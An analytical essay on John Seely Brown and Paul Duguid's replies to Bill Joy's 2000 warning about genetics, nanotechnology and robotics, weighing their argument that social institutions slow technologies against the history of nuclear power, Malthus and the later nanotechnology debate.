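# John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid's reply to Bill Joy

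## Joy's warning and the two authors who answered it

Bill Joy's essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) appeared in the April issue of the American technology magazine *Wired*. Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could drive humans extinct, and he proposed that people stop pursuing some of the knowledge behind them. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid's *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000) appeared on 13 April in *The Industry Standard*, a magazine about the internet business. Brown was chief scientist of Xerox, and Duguid was a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. They took the dangers seriously and were grateful to Joy for raising them, but argued that he had overlooked the governments, courts, protest movements and markets that slow or redirect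 a technology. Two longer versions of the reply followed. The dispute is about how to forecast what a new technology will do, and whether a society that has begun to develop something dangerous can still hold it back.

### What Joy feared

Joy had spent his career building computers. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he wrote software that grew into the university's version of the Unix operating system. He co-founded Sun and helped design three families of microprocessor there. Walker writes in *An Interview with Bill Joy* that President Clinton made Joy co-chairman of the Presidential Information Technology Advisory Committee in 1997.

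Joy dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he talked with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher John Searle in a hotel bar. Kurzweil expected humans to become robots or merge with them. Joy had always considered such talk science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil, and he left with part of the manuscript of Kurzweil's next book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. It quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people. The passage described people drifting into such dependence on machines that switching them off would amount to suicide. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane, but he also thought the passage needed an answer. He took his worries to his friend Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer, who replied that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them.

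Joy's case rests mainly on self-replication, the ability of an organism or machine to copy itself. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered microbe or self-copying machine can multiply, and whoever released it may have no way to recall it. Joy knew a mild form of the problem from computer networks, where a self-copying program can at worst disable a machine or bring down a network. With the newer technologies, the copying would happen in the physical world.

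Joy feared that genetic engineering could lead to a "White Plague", a name taken from a Frank Herbert novel in which a molecular biologist, driven mad by the murder of his family, releases a disease that kills selectively. In nanotechnology, or engineering at the scale of molecules, he feared "assemblers", devices that the engineer Eric Drexler had imagined building almost any product molecule by molecule. Assemblers that copied themselves without limit might destroy the biosphere, an outcome that specialists called "grey goo". After talking with physicists, Joy had once believed that nanotechnology might never work. Then, in the summer of 1999, one of them told him that circuits made of single molecules had become practical, and Joy came to think that the breakthrough to assemblers was likely within twenty years.

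In robotics, Joy expected computers to be a million times as powerful by about 2030 as the personal computers of 2000, which might make an intelligent robot possible. From there, he wrote, "it is only a small step to a robot species", meaning robots that make evolved copies of themselves. He gave that step one sentence, though much depends on it.

Joy also worried about who could do the damage. A nuclear weapon requires rare materials and closely guarded information, and the biological and chemical weapons programmes of the twentieth century tended to be large. The new technologies would need neither large plants nor scarce materials, so an individual or small group with the right knowledge could do what had once taken a state. Joy called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Commerce made the danger harder to contain, because governments had developed the older weapons largely in their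 own laboratories, while companies were developing the new technologies for profit and in competition with one another. If he was right, arms control could not rely on its usual methods, since inspectors would have no uranium to count and few large sites to watch.

### Relinquishment

Joy used the atomic bomb as his example of how such work gets out of hand. Fear that Hitler might build one first had driven the American project, but the physicists carried on after Germany surrendered, mainly, Joy thought, because of the momentum they had built up. He saw the same thing happening in 2000, driven by profit and curiosity instead of war. People were entering the new century, he wrote, "with no plan, no control, no brakes". He thought they could still take control, but that their last chance was close and they might miss it. The final step to self-replication might be smaller and easier than the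 first atomic test, and could come as suddenly as the cloning of a mammal had.

Joy's remedy was relinquishment, which meant limiting the pursuit of certain knowledge to stop people from developing technologies judged too dangerous. He settled on it after rejecting the alternatives. Moving into space would leave most people behind and might not escape the same dangers. Defensive shields, such as the nanotechnological "immune system" that Drexler had proposed for the biosphere, might attack the biosphere itself. As precedents, Joy cited the 1972 and 1993 treaties against biological and chemical weapons, and the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons, which rested on the reasoning that others could easily copy them once they existed.

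Joy acknowledged that his proposal would demand a lot. The military and commercial uses of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics are hard to separate, so inspectors would have to check ordinary companies on an unprecedented scale, both at physical sites and in cyberspace. People would resist to protect their privacy and trade secrets. Scientists and engineers would need a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath, and the courage to report breaches even if doing so harmed them. Joy never listed the research he wanted stopped, which makes the proposal hard to judge. He thought humanity would first have to agree on where it wanted to go.

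Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, the longest version of their reply, described Joy's suggestion as a refusal by principled individuals to work on dangerous technologies. That is not entirely fair, because Joy's plan relies heavily on treaties and inspections, which are social institutions too. When he complained about missing brakes, he meant that nobody had yet put controls on these three technologies.

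### Brown, Duguid and their book

Brown had worked in artificial intelligence. He studied physics and mathematics, then took a doctorate in computer and communication sciences at the University of Michigan. Judging by the titles in Gelfand's *Selective Bibliography* (2007), he worked through the 1970s and 1980s on computer tutors, the systematic mistakes pupils make in addition and subtraction, and programs that reason about physical systems. By 2000 he had directed PARC, Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, for ten years. Duguid was a specialist in social and cultural studies in education at Berkeley and a consultant to PARC. He had written about the past and the predicted future of the printed book.

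The two had published together since 1989, when they and Allan Collins wrote a paper on "situated cognition", the idea that what people learn depends on the activity and setting in which they learn it. Their 1991 paper on "communities of practice" applied the idea to the workplace, where people learn much of a job from one another. They pursued the same interest in what surrounds a person or a tool throughout the book they published in March 2000.

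Brown and Duguid began *The Social Life of Information* with a driver who has tunnel vision. He sees where he wants to go and little else, while his passengers watch the cyclists and gateposts he is about to hit. Brown and Duguid used the term "tunnel vision" for looking at a technology alone and missing the people and institutions around it. They gave the example of a Berkeley colleague who praised the university's digital library for putting him in direct touch with information. He left out the publishers, editors and cataloguers who made this possible, and the students who scanned the books. Designers make the same mistake. Brown and Duguid called the result tunnel design, in which a tool ignores the resources people rely on and so creates as many problems as it solves.

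In the first chapter of *The Social Life of Information*, Brown and Duguid gave the name "endism" to the habit of announcing that a new technology will end some established part of life. Their list of things said to be ending included the press, universities, firms, politics, cities and the nation-state. They accepted that particular newspapers and companies would fail, but doubted that people would soon manage without any institutions, each alone with a supply of information. The history of the paperless office gives their view some support. *Business Week* predicted in 1975 that it was close, but over the following decade offices acquired faster printers, faster copiers and the fax machine.

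Behind endism they saw what they jokingly called 6-D vision, after six words that futurists liked:

- demassification, the break-up of mass production, mass media and mass society
- decentralization
- denationalization
- despacialization (their spelling), the fading importance of place
- disintermediation, the removal of middlemen
- disaggregation, the splitting of wholes into parts

The reply to Joy replaces "denationalization" with "demarketization" but makes the same point. Brown and Duguid accepted that all six trends were real. They objected to the assumption that society moves in one direction, from the complex to the simple and from the group to the individual.

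Brown and Duguid tested that assumption most fully on the size of firms. The economist Ronald Coase had explained in the 1930s that firms exist because finding suppliers and agreeing and enforcing contracts costs money, and an organisation can often do these things more cheaply than an individual. If information technology keeps cutting such costs, firms should shrink, and the business writers Larry Downes and Chunka Mui had announced a "Law of Diminishing Firms". Brown and Duguid countered with the merger wave of 1998, when seven of the ten largest mergers in history took place within six months. They added that removing middlemen often leaves the survivors with more power, so disintermediation can work against decentralization. They declined to propose a law of growing firms instead, because that would only have replaced one simple extrapolation with another. All this is good evidence against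 simple extrapolation, but it is much less help in predicting which way a given technology will go, and Brown and Duguid themselves described the book as one more of questions than answers.

### From optimists to a pessimist

Nearly all the forecasters the book criticizes were enthusiasts: Bill Gates, the futurist Alvin Toffler, Nicholas Negroponte of MIT, and Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*. Gloomier writers appear mostly in asides and notes. So when Joy's essay came out in *Wired*, Brown and Duguid had a critique ready, but they had to apply it to a pessimist instead of optimists. Their April article even opens with an example from the book, the forecast of a nuclear power plant in every home, which they had used there to show futurists missing the social forces ahead.

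In their 2001 chapter, Brown and Duguid called a future that does not need humans "the ultimate example of 'endism'", because it added humanity to the list of things predicted to end. Endism usually came from optimists, and Joy was a pessimist, but they held that both camps reasoned from technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and determines what happens to society. Anyone who holds this belief can predict the future from the technology alone and then judge whether that future is good or bad.

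Joy fits that description only in part. He predicted intelligent robots from the growth of computing power, and he wrote that technical progress "can take on a life of its own". But when he quoted Thoreau's remark that the railroad rides upon us, he was urging people to fight that condition. He also proposed relinquishment, which a thorough determinist would have no reason to do.

The book's evidence has another weakness as a reply to Joy. An office goes paperless only if many people change their habits, so their reluctance is enough to defeat the forecast. Joy feared acts that a few people could carry out without anyone else's consent, and copies that would then spread by themselves. Public indifference would not stop an epidemic, for example. Brown and Duguid had little to say on this point in April 2000, and they discussed self-replication at length only in the later chapter.

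Their own position, that technology and society continually shape each other, was already widely accepted in science and technology studies (STS). STS researchers often study the detailed history of a particular device to learn how engineers, users, firms and regulators together shaped what it became, and most reject technological determinism. Brown and Duguid did not claim that their position was new. They called the literature too vast to cover and, in a note, referred readers to *The Social Construction of Technological Systems*, a 1987 collection edited by Wiebe Bijker, Thomas Hughes and Trevor Pinch, and to the economist Paul David's work on the QWERTY keyboard.

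### The three versions and the reprint

The April article is short, at seven pages in its later reprint. The second version comes from a workshop on the societal implications of nanotechnology at the US National Science Foundation in Washington. The workshop took place on 28 and 29 September 2000, according to *NSET releases report on societal implications of nanotechnology*, a notice from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded to prepare society for such technologies. The 280-page report came out in March 2001.

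The third version is the chapter Brown and Duguid wrote for *The Invisible Future*, a collection Peter Denning edited for McGraw-Hill. Brown's website dates the book to 2001, while Gelfand, who lists the chapter at 28 pages, gives 2002. The chapter quotes a *New York Times* report of 25 January 2001 on the troubles of genetically modified food, so Brown and Duguid were still working on it early that year.

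The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) reprinted the April article in a special section of its *Science and Technology Policy Yearbook 2001*. The Foresight Institute's *AAAS examines impacts of nanotechnology* (2001) lists the section's contents: Joy's full essay, Brown and Duguid's reply, another response by Michael Dertouzos of MIT, and a paper by Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz of Columbia University from the same September workshop.

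## The argument that society can slow a technology, 2000–2001

### The reactor in every home

Brown and Duguid's case against Joy begins with a prediction futurists made in the 1950s, when industrial reactors were barely past the design stage, that every home would have a nuclear plant. The futurists expected innovation to make reactors small and cheap, mass production to spread them, and the power monopolies, the city and the large corporation to decline. In the April article, Brown and Duguid wrote that this reasoning still looks inescapable until one notices that it considers only technology. They listed what the futurists had missed: the environmental movement, antinuclear protests, concerned scientists, regulators, treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, and the worried neighbours of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, where reactors failed in 1979 and 1986. Together, they wrote,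 these forces "slowed the nuclear juggernaut to a crawl".

Brown and Duguid call this mutual shaping of technology and society coevolution, and it implies that nobody can forecast either one alone. The printing press and the railroad changed societies, but governments, courts, professional networks and markets also influenced how the press and the railroad developed. The April article gives a small example, the PalmPilot, a pocket organiser, and the Game Boy. Both were simple enough to sell widely, and after that a confused owner could nearly always find an experienced user to ask. Coevolution is a good reason to distrust a forecast based only on laboratory work, but it is not yet a reason for comfort, because society can speed a technology up as easily as slow it down. Brown and Duguid acknowledged as much when they wrote that each side "drives, restrains and accelerates" change in the other.

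Brown and Duguid also accused futurists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", by which they meant treating every step after the first as trivial. They thought Joy had done this three times: in going from genetic engineering to a "white plague", from computer simulations to runaway nanotechnology, and from self-copying peptides (short chains of amino acids) to a robot species. Their 2001 chapter added older examples. In 1940 the Caltech physicist R. M. Langer promised readers of *Collier's* magazine a uranium plant the size of a typewriter that would power a car, and said the remaining difficulties were "difficulties of detail". A 1945 book predicted that manufacturers would replace 30 million cars with atomic ones within a few years, although nobody had built an atomic car engine.

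The chapter also mentions a counterexample, the World Wide Web, which grew explosively after the release of the Mosaic browser, though hardly anyone had predicted it. If forecasters tend to miss such growth, the fact that no one can see a route to disaster is only weak evidence that none exists.

### What stopped nuclear power

The household reactor is a poor example of society slowing a technology, because it never got far enough for anyone to need to stop it. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, wrote in 1945 that he did not expect nuclear units to run cars or aeroplanes. *A skeptic's view of nuclear energy* explains that economies of scale then pushed the industry towards very large reactors, the opposite of what a household plant would require. The protesters and regulators on the April list were fighting large power stations, and their effect on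 those stations is a better test of the argument.

In the 2001 chapter, Brown and Duguid wrote that as late as 1974 experts were predicting some 4,000 nuclear plants in the United States by the end of the century, and that the actual number was about 100. They named no source, and the official American forecast was much lower. In December 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission predicted between 850 and 1,400 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in the United States in 2000, and between 2,450 and 3,950 worldwide, according to Goodman and Krymm's *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*. A large reactor supplies about one gigawatt, so 4,000 plants fits the top of the world forecast and is about three times the top of the American one. Brown and Duguid, or whoever they relied on, probably mistook a world figure for an American one. The error does little harm to their point, because even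 the commission's lowest American forecast was nearly nine times the actual capacity in 2000, which the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Game Changers for Nuclear Energy* puts at 98 gigawatts.

The timing is a bigger problem for Brown and Duguid's argument. In March 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission (1974) counted 207 American units, of which 44 had licences to operate, 54 were under construction and 109 were on order. Then orders collapsed. According to *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* (1984), a report to Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment, all the plants then running or under active construction had been ordered by the end of 1974, five years before Three Mile Island and twelve before Chernobyl. Official expectations were falling too. According to a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the government cut its low forecast for 2000 from 850 gigawatts to 625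 in 1975, and GAO, the congressional audit office, put the capacity implied by expectations just before Three Mile Island at 340. The neighbours of the two failed reactors may help to explain why the industry never recovered, but they cannot have caused its first decline.

Much of that decline had economic causes. Oil prices quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, and forecasters lowered their estimates of how much energy Americans would use. Lane (1977) reviewed these forecasts in *Consensus Forecast of U.S. Energy Supply and Demand to the Year 2000*. Those that assumed historical growth averaged 192 quadrillion British thermal units for 2000, but Lane thought 120 to 150 more likely. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, utilities were meanwhile running short of cash, facing harder terms from lenders and losing confidence that demand would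 keep growing. The Office of Technology Assessment also pointed to a mistake by the industry, which had committed itself to large reactors before it had finished any.

Cost and politics are hard to separate, though, because protest can raise costs. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) describes how, in the 1970s, new civil society groups and ambitious politicians broke up a close alliance of utilities, the Atomic Energy Commission and a congressional committee, and forced a new system of regulation on the industry. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) reports that nuclear plants cost more to build in states with more pro-environmental politics, but coal plants did not, as one would expect if local opposition was raising costs.

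How much it added is uncertain. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, found that indirect costs such as engineering services, site supervision and temporary buildings made up 72 per cent of the increase in the cost of a standard American design between 1976 and 1987. Proliferating safety rules helped raise these indirect costs, as did rework, constant design changes and low morale. The researchers could isolate the effect of safety oversight only for the containment building, the airtight shell around the reactor, where direct interference with construction accounted for about 30 per cent of the cost increase from 1976 to 2017. That building is only 3 to 4 per cent of a plant's cost, so the share may not hold for the rest. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, puts more weight on politics, arguing that the escalation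 reflected policy choices because several other countries avoided it.

The best evidence for Brown and Duguid's view comes from nuclear power after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, found that growth in the number of nuclear plants fell immediately and permanently after the accident, mainly in democracies. An earlier version, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, traced the fall to longer construction delays in those countries. Public fear and competing energy interests both played a part. In the United States, donations from fossil-fuel companies rose after the accident and were associated with more votes against nuclear power. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions became much more likely to speak against it.

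So society did slow nuclear power, but no one directed the slowdown. Makarin and colleagues estimate that the lost reactors cost the world about 318 million years of life through air pollution, though they caution against taking the figure literally. They also estimate that democracies kept older and more accident-prone plants running for longer. By 2001, Brown and Duguid had moved some way towards this messier account. In the chapter, they added fiscal limits, technical problems, military interests, coal and gas producers and even envy between countries to the list of forces. All of this supports their complaint about tunnel vision, but gives much less support to the hope that society will slow the right technology at the right time.

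### A replicator needs no customers

Society also has an unusual number of chances to block a power station. The project needs a utility, a lender, a licence and a site where neighbours may object, and the standard American schedule in 1974 allowed eight years from contract to commercial operation. Joy's worst cases need none of this. Courts, boycotts and nervous investors can restrain people who want to sell or use a technology openly, but they can do little about a single malicious user and nothing about the copies a self-replicating technology makes.

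Brown and Duguid addressed this objection directly only in the 2001 chapter, where they quoted Joy's fear of "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". They replied that every replicator depends on an environment, which society can often change even when it cannot reach the replicator.

Brown and Duguid began with a case of replication out of control. Taxifolia, an Australasian seaweed, had escaped through aquarium outlet pipes and was spreading across the sea floor off France and California. They argued that it spread because it had found a favourable niche without predators, and because the native seaweeds it displaced could not organise against it. People could organise, and had limited disease through hand washing, sanitary codes, and rules on burial and the reporting of infections. They had slowed AIDS more by changing the practices that spread it than by attacking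 the virus. Computer users could disconnect a machine or switch it off, and could get the cure for a software virus over the same network that spread it.

On artificial replicators, Brown and Duguid relied on Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher who had worked at Xerox's research centre. Merkle wrote that such systems "function in carefully controlled artificial environments". He thought it was hard to design one that could copy itself even there, and harder still to give it the adaptability that living things had acquired over hundreds of millions of years. A nanodevice or robot on its way to self-replication would therefore be weak at first, and its makers could control it through the things it depended on.

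This is a good argument about machines. A device that needs purified materials and a special power supply will not consume the biosphere, and its designers would have to work hard to remove those needs. But the argument is about how difficult the engineering is, not what is possible, so it has to be checked again as the engineering improves.

The argument is much weaker for engineered organisms. They already have the adaptability that Merkle thought so hard to design, and the environment they need may be the human body. Brown and Duguid replied that a virus must not be "too efficient", because one that kills its hosts too quickly destroys its means of reproduction. That limits how long a virus can last, but not how many people it can kill first. A virus that spreads before its victims fall ill can kill a great many of them and still reproduce, and a person who releases one may not care whether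 it survives. Collective defence also takes time. AIDS had killed millions of people by 2001, despite what public health campaigns had achieved.

Their account of laboratories has a similar gap. They argued that competing and collaborating laboratories watch one another, which makes leaks less likely and easier to trace, and spreads the knowledge needed for countermeasures. This could well restrain a careless scientist at a university, but it would do less about someone working alone, and knowledge that helps a defender can also help an attacker. In a note on Theodore Kaczynski, the bomber whom Joy had quoted, Brown and Duguid granted that people who cut themselves off from social networks can be a significant threat, "though hardly to society as a whole". That was true of Kaczynski, who used letter bombs, but Joy was asking whether it would still be true of someone with an engineered virus.

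Brown and Duguid narrowed the claim they were defending. They wrote that people might do "savage things" with the new technologies, but that the gap between such acts and the destruction of all society was more like the gap between a million and infinity than the gap between one and a million. This argument has some force against a prediction of human extinction, but it offers little to anyone worried about an epidemic that kills a tenth of humanity.

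### Malthus and the warning that defeats itself

Brown and Duguid pointed out that fear of self-replication is older than any of Joy's technologies. Thomas Malthus had raised it about human beings at the end of the eighteenth century. He supposed that an unchecked population doubles every 25 years, while the food supply grows in the same time only by a fixed amount, equal to the initial supply. After 200 years, or eight doublings, the population would be 256 times its original size and the food supply nine times, leaving each person less than 4 per cent of the original ration.

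The world's population actually grew about sixfold over those two centuries, doubling roughly every 77 years. In the 2001 chapter, Brown and Duguid treated Malthus's projection as a plain case of tunnel vision, in which he extended two curves and missed what industry, farming and city life would do to both. This was a little unfair, because in a passage they quote in a note, Malthus wrote that "the strong law of necessity" would constantly hold population down to the level of the food supply. He used the figure of 256 to show that something must intervene, so the smaller real figure does not refute him by itself.

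Brown and Duguid also make a stronger point against him in their note. The largest families are found in poor countries and the smallest in rich ones, roughly the reverse of what his argument implies. If the food supply only kept pace with a sixfold increase in population, it grew by less than the ninefold he had allowed. His larger mistake was about how people would behave once they were better fed, which fits Brown and Duguid's case well.

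Brown and Duguid treated Malthus differently in the two versions. In April 2000, they grouped him with H. G. Wells, who a century later had feared that technology was outrunning society. They argued that both men, by sounding an alarm, "helped prevent the very future they were so certain would come about". Such "self-unfulfilling" prophecies, usually called self-defeating, fail to come true because people act on them.

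In the 2001 chapter, Brown and Duguid dropped Wells and presented Malthus as a danger in his own right. Malthus proposed making life so hard for the poor that they would stop having children, and his extrapolations provided a rationale for the repressive Poor Laws of the nineteenth century, which governed relief for the destitute. Brown and Duguid now drew the lesson that an exaggerated threat can lead to a cruel response. They feared that overestimating the new technologies might similarly make civil liberties look like "an expendable luxury". That is a fair worry about relinquishment, given the inspections it would require.

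The second use of Malthus is better supported than the first. The April article gives no example of anyone who averted famine because Malthus had warned of it, and the chapter credits higher farm output and the move to cities, neither of which was a response to him. The chapter instead uses Oppenheimer as the self-defeating prophet. He is a better example, because governments did build institutions to control nuclear weapons and materials after the war, but the absence of a nuclear war does not show that the warnings prevented one.

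That difficulty affects every self-defeating prophecy. A false alarm and an alarm that people heeded both end without a disaster. To tell them apart, one has to identify what people did and show that it prevented the disaster. The April article says that planned collective action had forestalled the Y2K computer problem, but Brown and Duguid did not examine what would have happened without that action.

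Reassurance can also defeat itself. If people conclude from Malthus and Oppenheimer that society always responds in time, they have less reason to respond, and society becomes less likely to cope. Brown and Duguid wrote in the chapter that they were not encouraging complacency, and that society must take "the necessary action" to prove prophecies of doom wrong. Their hope that Joy would be proved wrong therefore depended on enough readers continuing to take him seriously. They also thought Joy's essay carried the opposite risk, that a sense of inescapable gloom would discourage people from acting. Both effects are plausible, and Brown and Duguid offered no evidence about which is stronger.

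### Institutions that take time

In the April article, Brown and Duguid criticised Malthus, Wells and Joy for giving little thought to how to respond to the alarm, but their advice hardly went beyond consulting and educating the public early. The chapter goes much further, which is probably the most important difference between the two. Brown and Duguid now wrote that Joy's nightmare showed a need for "radically new institutions", and that society should put as much energy into inventing them as it had put into the technology.

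Brown and Duguid's model was the United States at the start of the twentieth century, as the political scientist Robert Putnam describes it in *Bowling Alone*. The late nineteenth century had brought telephones, electric power and mass migration into badly built and corrupt cities. Americans responded with anti-trust law and many new associations, among them the American Civil Liberties Union, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, the American Red Cross and the Sierra Club. The precedent is encouraging, but Americans did not face a threat that could copy itself, and their response took decades. Brown and Duguid placed it in the early years of the new century, but the Red Cross dates from 1881 and the Sierra Club from 1892.

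Brown and Duguid's other precedent was the atomic age, and the institutions they praised included the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission belonged to the alliance that *Uranium Triangle* describes, and outsiders had to break up that alliance before regulation became stricter. A new institution can end up serving the technology it is supposed to restrain. They did not discuss how to prevent this, or say what form and powers the new bodies for genetics, nanotechnology and robotics should have.

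Brown and Duguid admitted in the workshop paper that institutions of this kind take time to develop, and that accelerating technology leaves less and less time for this. In an interview with Gill (2001), *Technology, Society, and the Future*, Brown said that society needed new institutions that could "move with the speed of the technological advance", and that people had only "a smattering of understanding" of what these would be. He expected the new institutions to use the internet to amplify voices that usually go unheard, as Greenpeace had done with a surprisingly small organisation. He also said that faster advances required people to work harder "to keep the co-evolution intact".

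This was a considerable concession. In a note to the 2001 chapter, Brown and Duguid had criticised the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart for claiming that technology and society no longer coevolved, with technology "erupting" while society fell behind. They objected that this claim assumes technology has a logic of its own, independent of society. But if people must work to maintain coevolution, then it can fail, and Engelbart's fear, which Joy shared, is reasonable.

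## How the reply was received and where it stands in the study of technology

### From the yearbook to the classroom

Students encountered Brown and Duguid's reply through the April article, one of its three versions. Albert Teich, an editor of the AAAS yearbook that reprinted the article, also included it in his textbook *Technology and the Future*. The 2014 reading list for Grinnell College's undergraduate course *Evolution of Technology* assigned the textbook's tenth edition, in which the six-page reply follows 23 pages by Joy.

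According to notes recorded by Grinnell College, a class that read both pieces credited Brown and Duguid with arguing that Joy thought too linearly, but concluded that they "fail to respond successfully" to him on replication, the risk of extinction and people's growing reliance on technology. One class is thin evidence of how readers in general received the reply, but its judgement of the April article seems right. The 2001 chapter, which the class had not been assigned, does answer Joy on replication. Neither version offers much of an answer on reliance, and coevolution may even make that worry worse, because a technology is harder to switch off once a society has adapted to it.

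Writers on nanotechnology mostly discussed Joy rather than the reply. In *Nanotechnology and unintended consequences*, a paper from the same National Science Foundation workshop that Brown and Duguid contributed to, Tenner (2001) named Joy and Drexler as the people who had drawn attention to self-replication. In *The Ethics of Nanotechnology*, Khushf (2004) called Joy perhaps the best representative of those who feared extinction, but thought molecular assemblers too marginal to dominate the field's ethics.

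### Joy's later statements

Joy does not seem to have answered Brown and Duguid in public. Neither his interview with Walker in 2000 nor the press report of his main San Francisco appearance in February 2001 mentions them. He did discuss their subject with Walker, saying that society lacked the institutional mechanisms to decide where technology should go and would "have to develop some new mechanisms". He also said that technology was evolving about a thousand times faster than culture, but gave no basis for the figure. His conclusion is close to the one Brown and Duguid reached in their chapter a year later.

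Joy also said he worried less about a James Bond villain than about a normal business venture with a disastrous outcome that nobody had foreseen. This helps Brown and Duguid's argument more than Joy may have realised, because courts, regulators and investors are used to dealing with businesses. Joy thought that policing would not readily catch such accidents either.

In February 2001 Joy debated five experts before an audience of 200 at Grace Cathedral. Scheinin (2001), in *Guiding Science*, a report for the *Mercury News*, listed three proposals: an oath for scientists, a price on risk in company accounts, and limits on the sharing of dangerous knowledge. The second would rely partly on the market for restraint, which is a social brake in Brown and Duguid's sense. The third conflicts with their chapter, in which they say laboratories stay safe partly because knowledge spreads among them.

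One of Joy's examples that evening supports both sides. Australian scientists trying to make a contraceptive vaccine for mice had accidentally created a disease that killed the mice, and their announcement could help both defenders and attackers.

The panel conceded little to Joy. James Heath, a nanotechnology researcher, called nanobots science fiction, and the roboticist Manuela Veloso offered to close her laboratory if Joy would shut down Sun Microsystems. The philosopher Philip Clayton came closest to Brown and Duguid's view, comparing technology to a supertanker that people can steer slowly but cannot stop.

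### Three other ways to reject relinquishment

Ray Kurzweil, whose book had started Joy worrying, agreed with him about the danger. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) wrote that he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought the technologies impossible. But he objected to Joy's remedy, arguing that giving up whole fields would drive the work underground and leave it to the least responsible people. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as banning machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment, or designing machines so that each must get its copying instructions from a secure central server.

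Kurzweil, like Brown and Duguid, pointed to the defences that had grown up against computer viruses and relied on Ralph Merkle's work on nanotechnology. But he made his forecasts by extending exponential curves, and expected the twenty-first century to bring as much progress as about 20,000 years would at a constant rate. Brown and Duguid's complaint about tunnel vision applies to him at least as well as to Joy.

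Max More, a philosopher who wanted technology to carry people beyond their biological limits, replied in May 2000 with the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*. He argued that relinquishment was both unworkable and wrong. It was unworkable because six billion people would never agree to it, and a partial version would disarm responsible people while leaving the most dangerous armed. It was wrong because the same technologies might cure disease and ageing, and More counted ordinary deaths as a "serial extinction" already under way. He added that he would not put survival first even if relinquishment made it more likely. Someone who shares Joy's values has no reason to accept that last claim, but the argument about disarmament does not depend on it.

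Michael Dertouzos of MIT doubted that anyone could make the judgements Joy wanted. In a passage quoted in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he wrote that people still cannot agree whether cars have been good for society, so they can hardly decide in advance which inventions to forgo. He advised waiting for evidence that the dangers were more than imaginary. Kurzweil, in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, also rejected relinquishment but did not share Dertouzos's doubts about what was feasible.

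Brown and Duguid also distrusted forecasts, but they concluded that planners should involve the public early. Their advice is safer. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can change a technology while it is young but do not yet know what harm it will do, and that by the time they know, changing it has become slow and expensive. If a technology can copy itself, waiting for evidence, as Dertouzos wanted, might mean waiting until an accident has happened.

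### The missing scholars

Scholars who study how technology and society shape each other were almost entirely absent from the debate over Joy, even though it fell within their field, according to Bennett and Sarewitz's *Too Little, Too Late?* (2005). The paper tells the early history of nanotechnology as three largely independent stories.

The first story is about research. Papers with "nano" in the title rose from 378 in 1990 to 23,015 in 2003, and the federal nanotechnology programme's budget rose from $270 million at its start in 2000 to $961 million in 2004. The second is about public hopes and fears. At least 37 novels between 1985 and 2000 imagined futures transformed by nanotechnology, but the popular press showed only modest interest until the year of Joy's essay, when mentions of the word rose from 183 to 423. Bennett and Sarewitz thought Joy might have contributed as much to this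 increase as the launch of the federal programme did.

The third story is about STS. The two searched the citation indexes for the social sciences and humanities and found hardly any interest in nanotechnology during the 1990s. Scholars took up the subject from about 2001, when research money became available. By then engineers, activists and novelists had settled what the public argument was about. The National Science Foundation spent only about $10 million on social research in four years, less than 0.4 per cent of federal spending on nanotechnology, while the Human Genome Project had to spend 5 per cent of its budget on such work.

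Bennett and Sarewitz also tried to explain why scientists attacked Joy so fiercely. They argued that if runaway self-replication is possible, there is a strong case for giving up some lines of research, and that most scientists found giving up research incomprehensible. "Because relinquishment is unthinkable, self-replication must be deemed impossible," they wrote. Some of the dismissals were sweeping. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, said of self-replicating nanobots, "It's not real now and will never be in the future." John Armstrong, a retired IBM executive, advised worried readers to rent a Woody Allen film.

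The two admitted that this was a guess about motives, and a motive for denying something does not make the denial false. Smalley also had a technical objection. Khushf reports that he accused Drexler of living in a pretend world where atoms go wherever a computer program sends them. There is also a more innocent explanation for the missing scholars. Schummer (2004) observed in *'Societal and Ethical Implications of Nanotechnology'* that researchers in almost every discipline were relabelling their work "nano", so a social scientist might struggle to decide what to study.

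Brown and Duguid do not fit this history neatly, because neither held a post in STS, yet they brought its central idea into the argument within weeks of Joy's essay and before the research money arrived. Bennett and Sarewitz do not mention them, even in their list of workshop authors who had asked harder questions about social change, although Sarewitz attended the workshop. Bennett and Sarewitz's account needs a small correction, but a magazine article by two outsiders hardly counts as participation by the discipline.

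The theory about motives fits Brown and Duguid less well. Brown had as much reason as anyone to defend the research, since he was chief scientist of Xerox, which had a stake in it. He and Duguid wrote that both Merkle and Drexler had worked with them at Xerox's research centre. Yet they said that simulations had shown nanodevices to be feasible in theory. They defended the research by arguing that practical devices were decades away and that society could control them, so they did not need to call anything impossible. A sceptic could reply that "decades away" served the same purpose, since it also meant that nobody had to stop.

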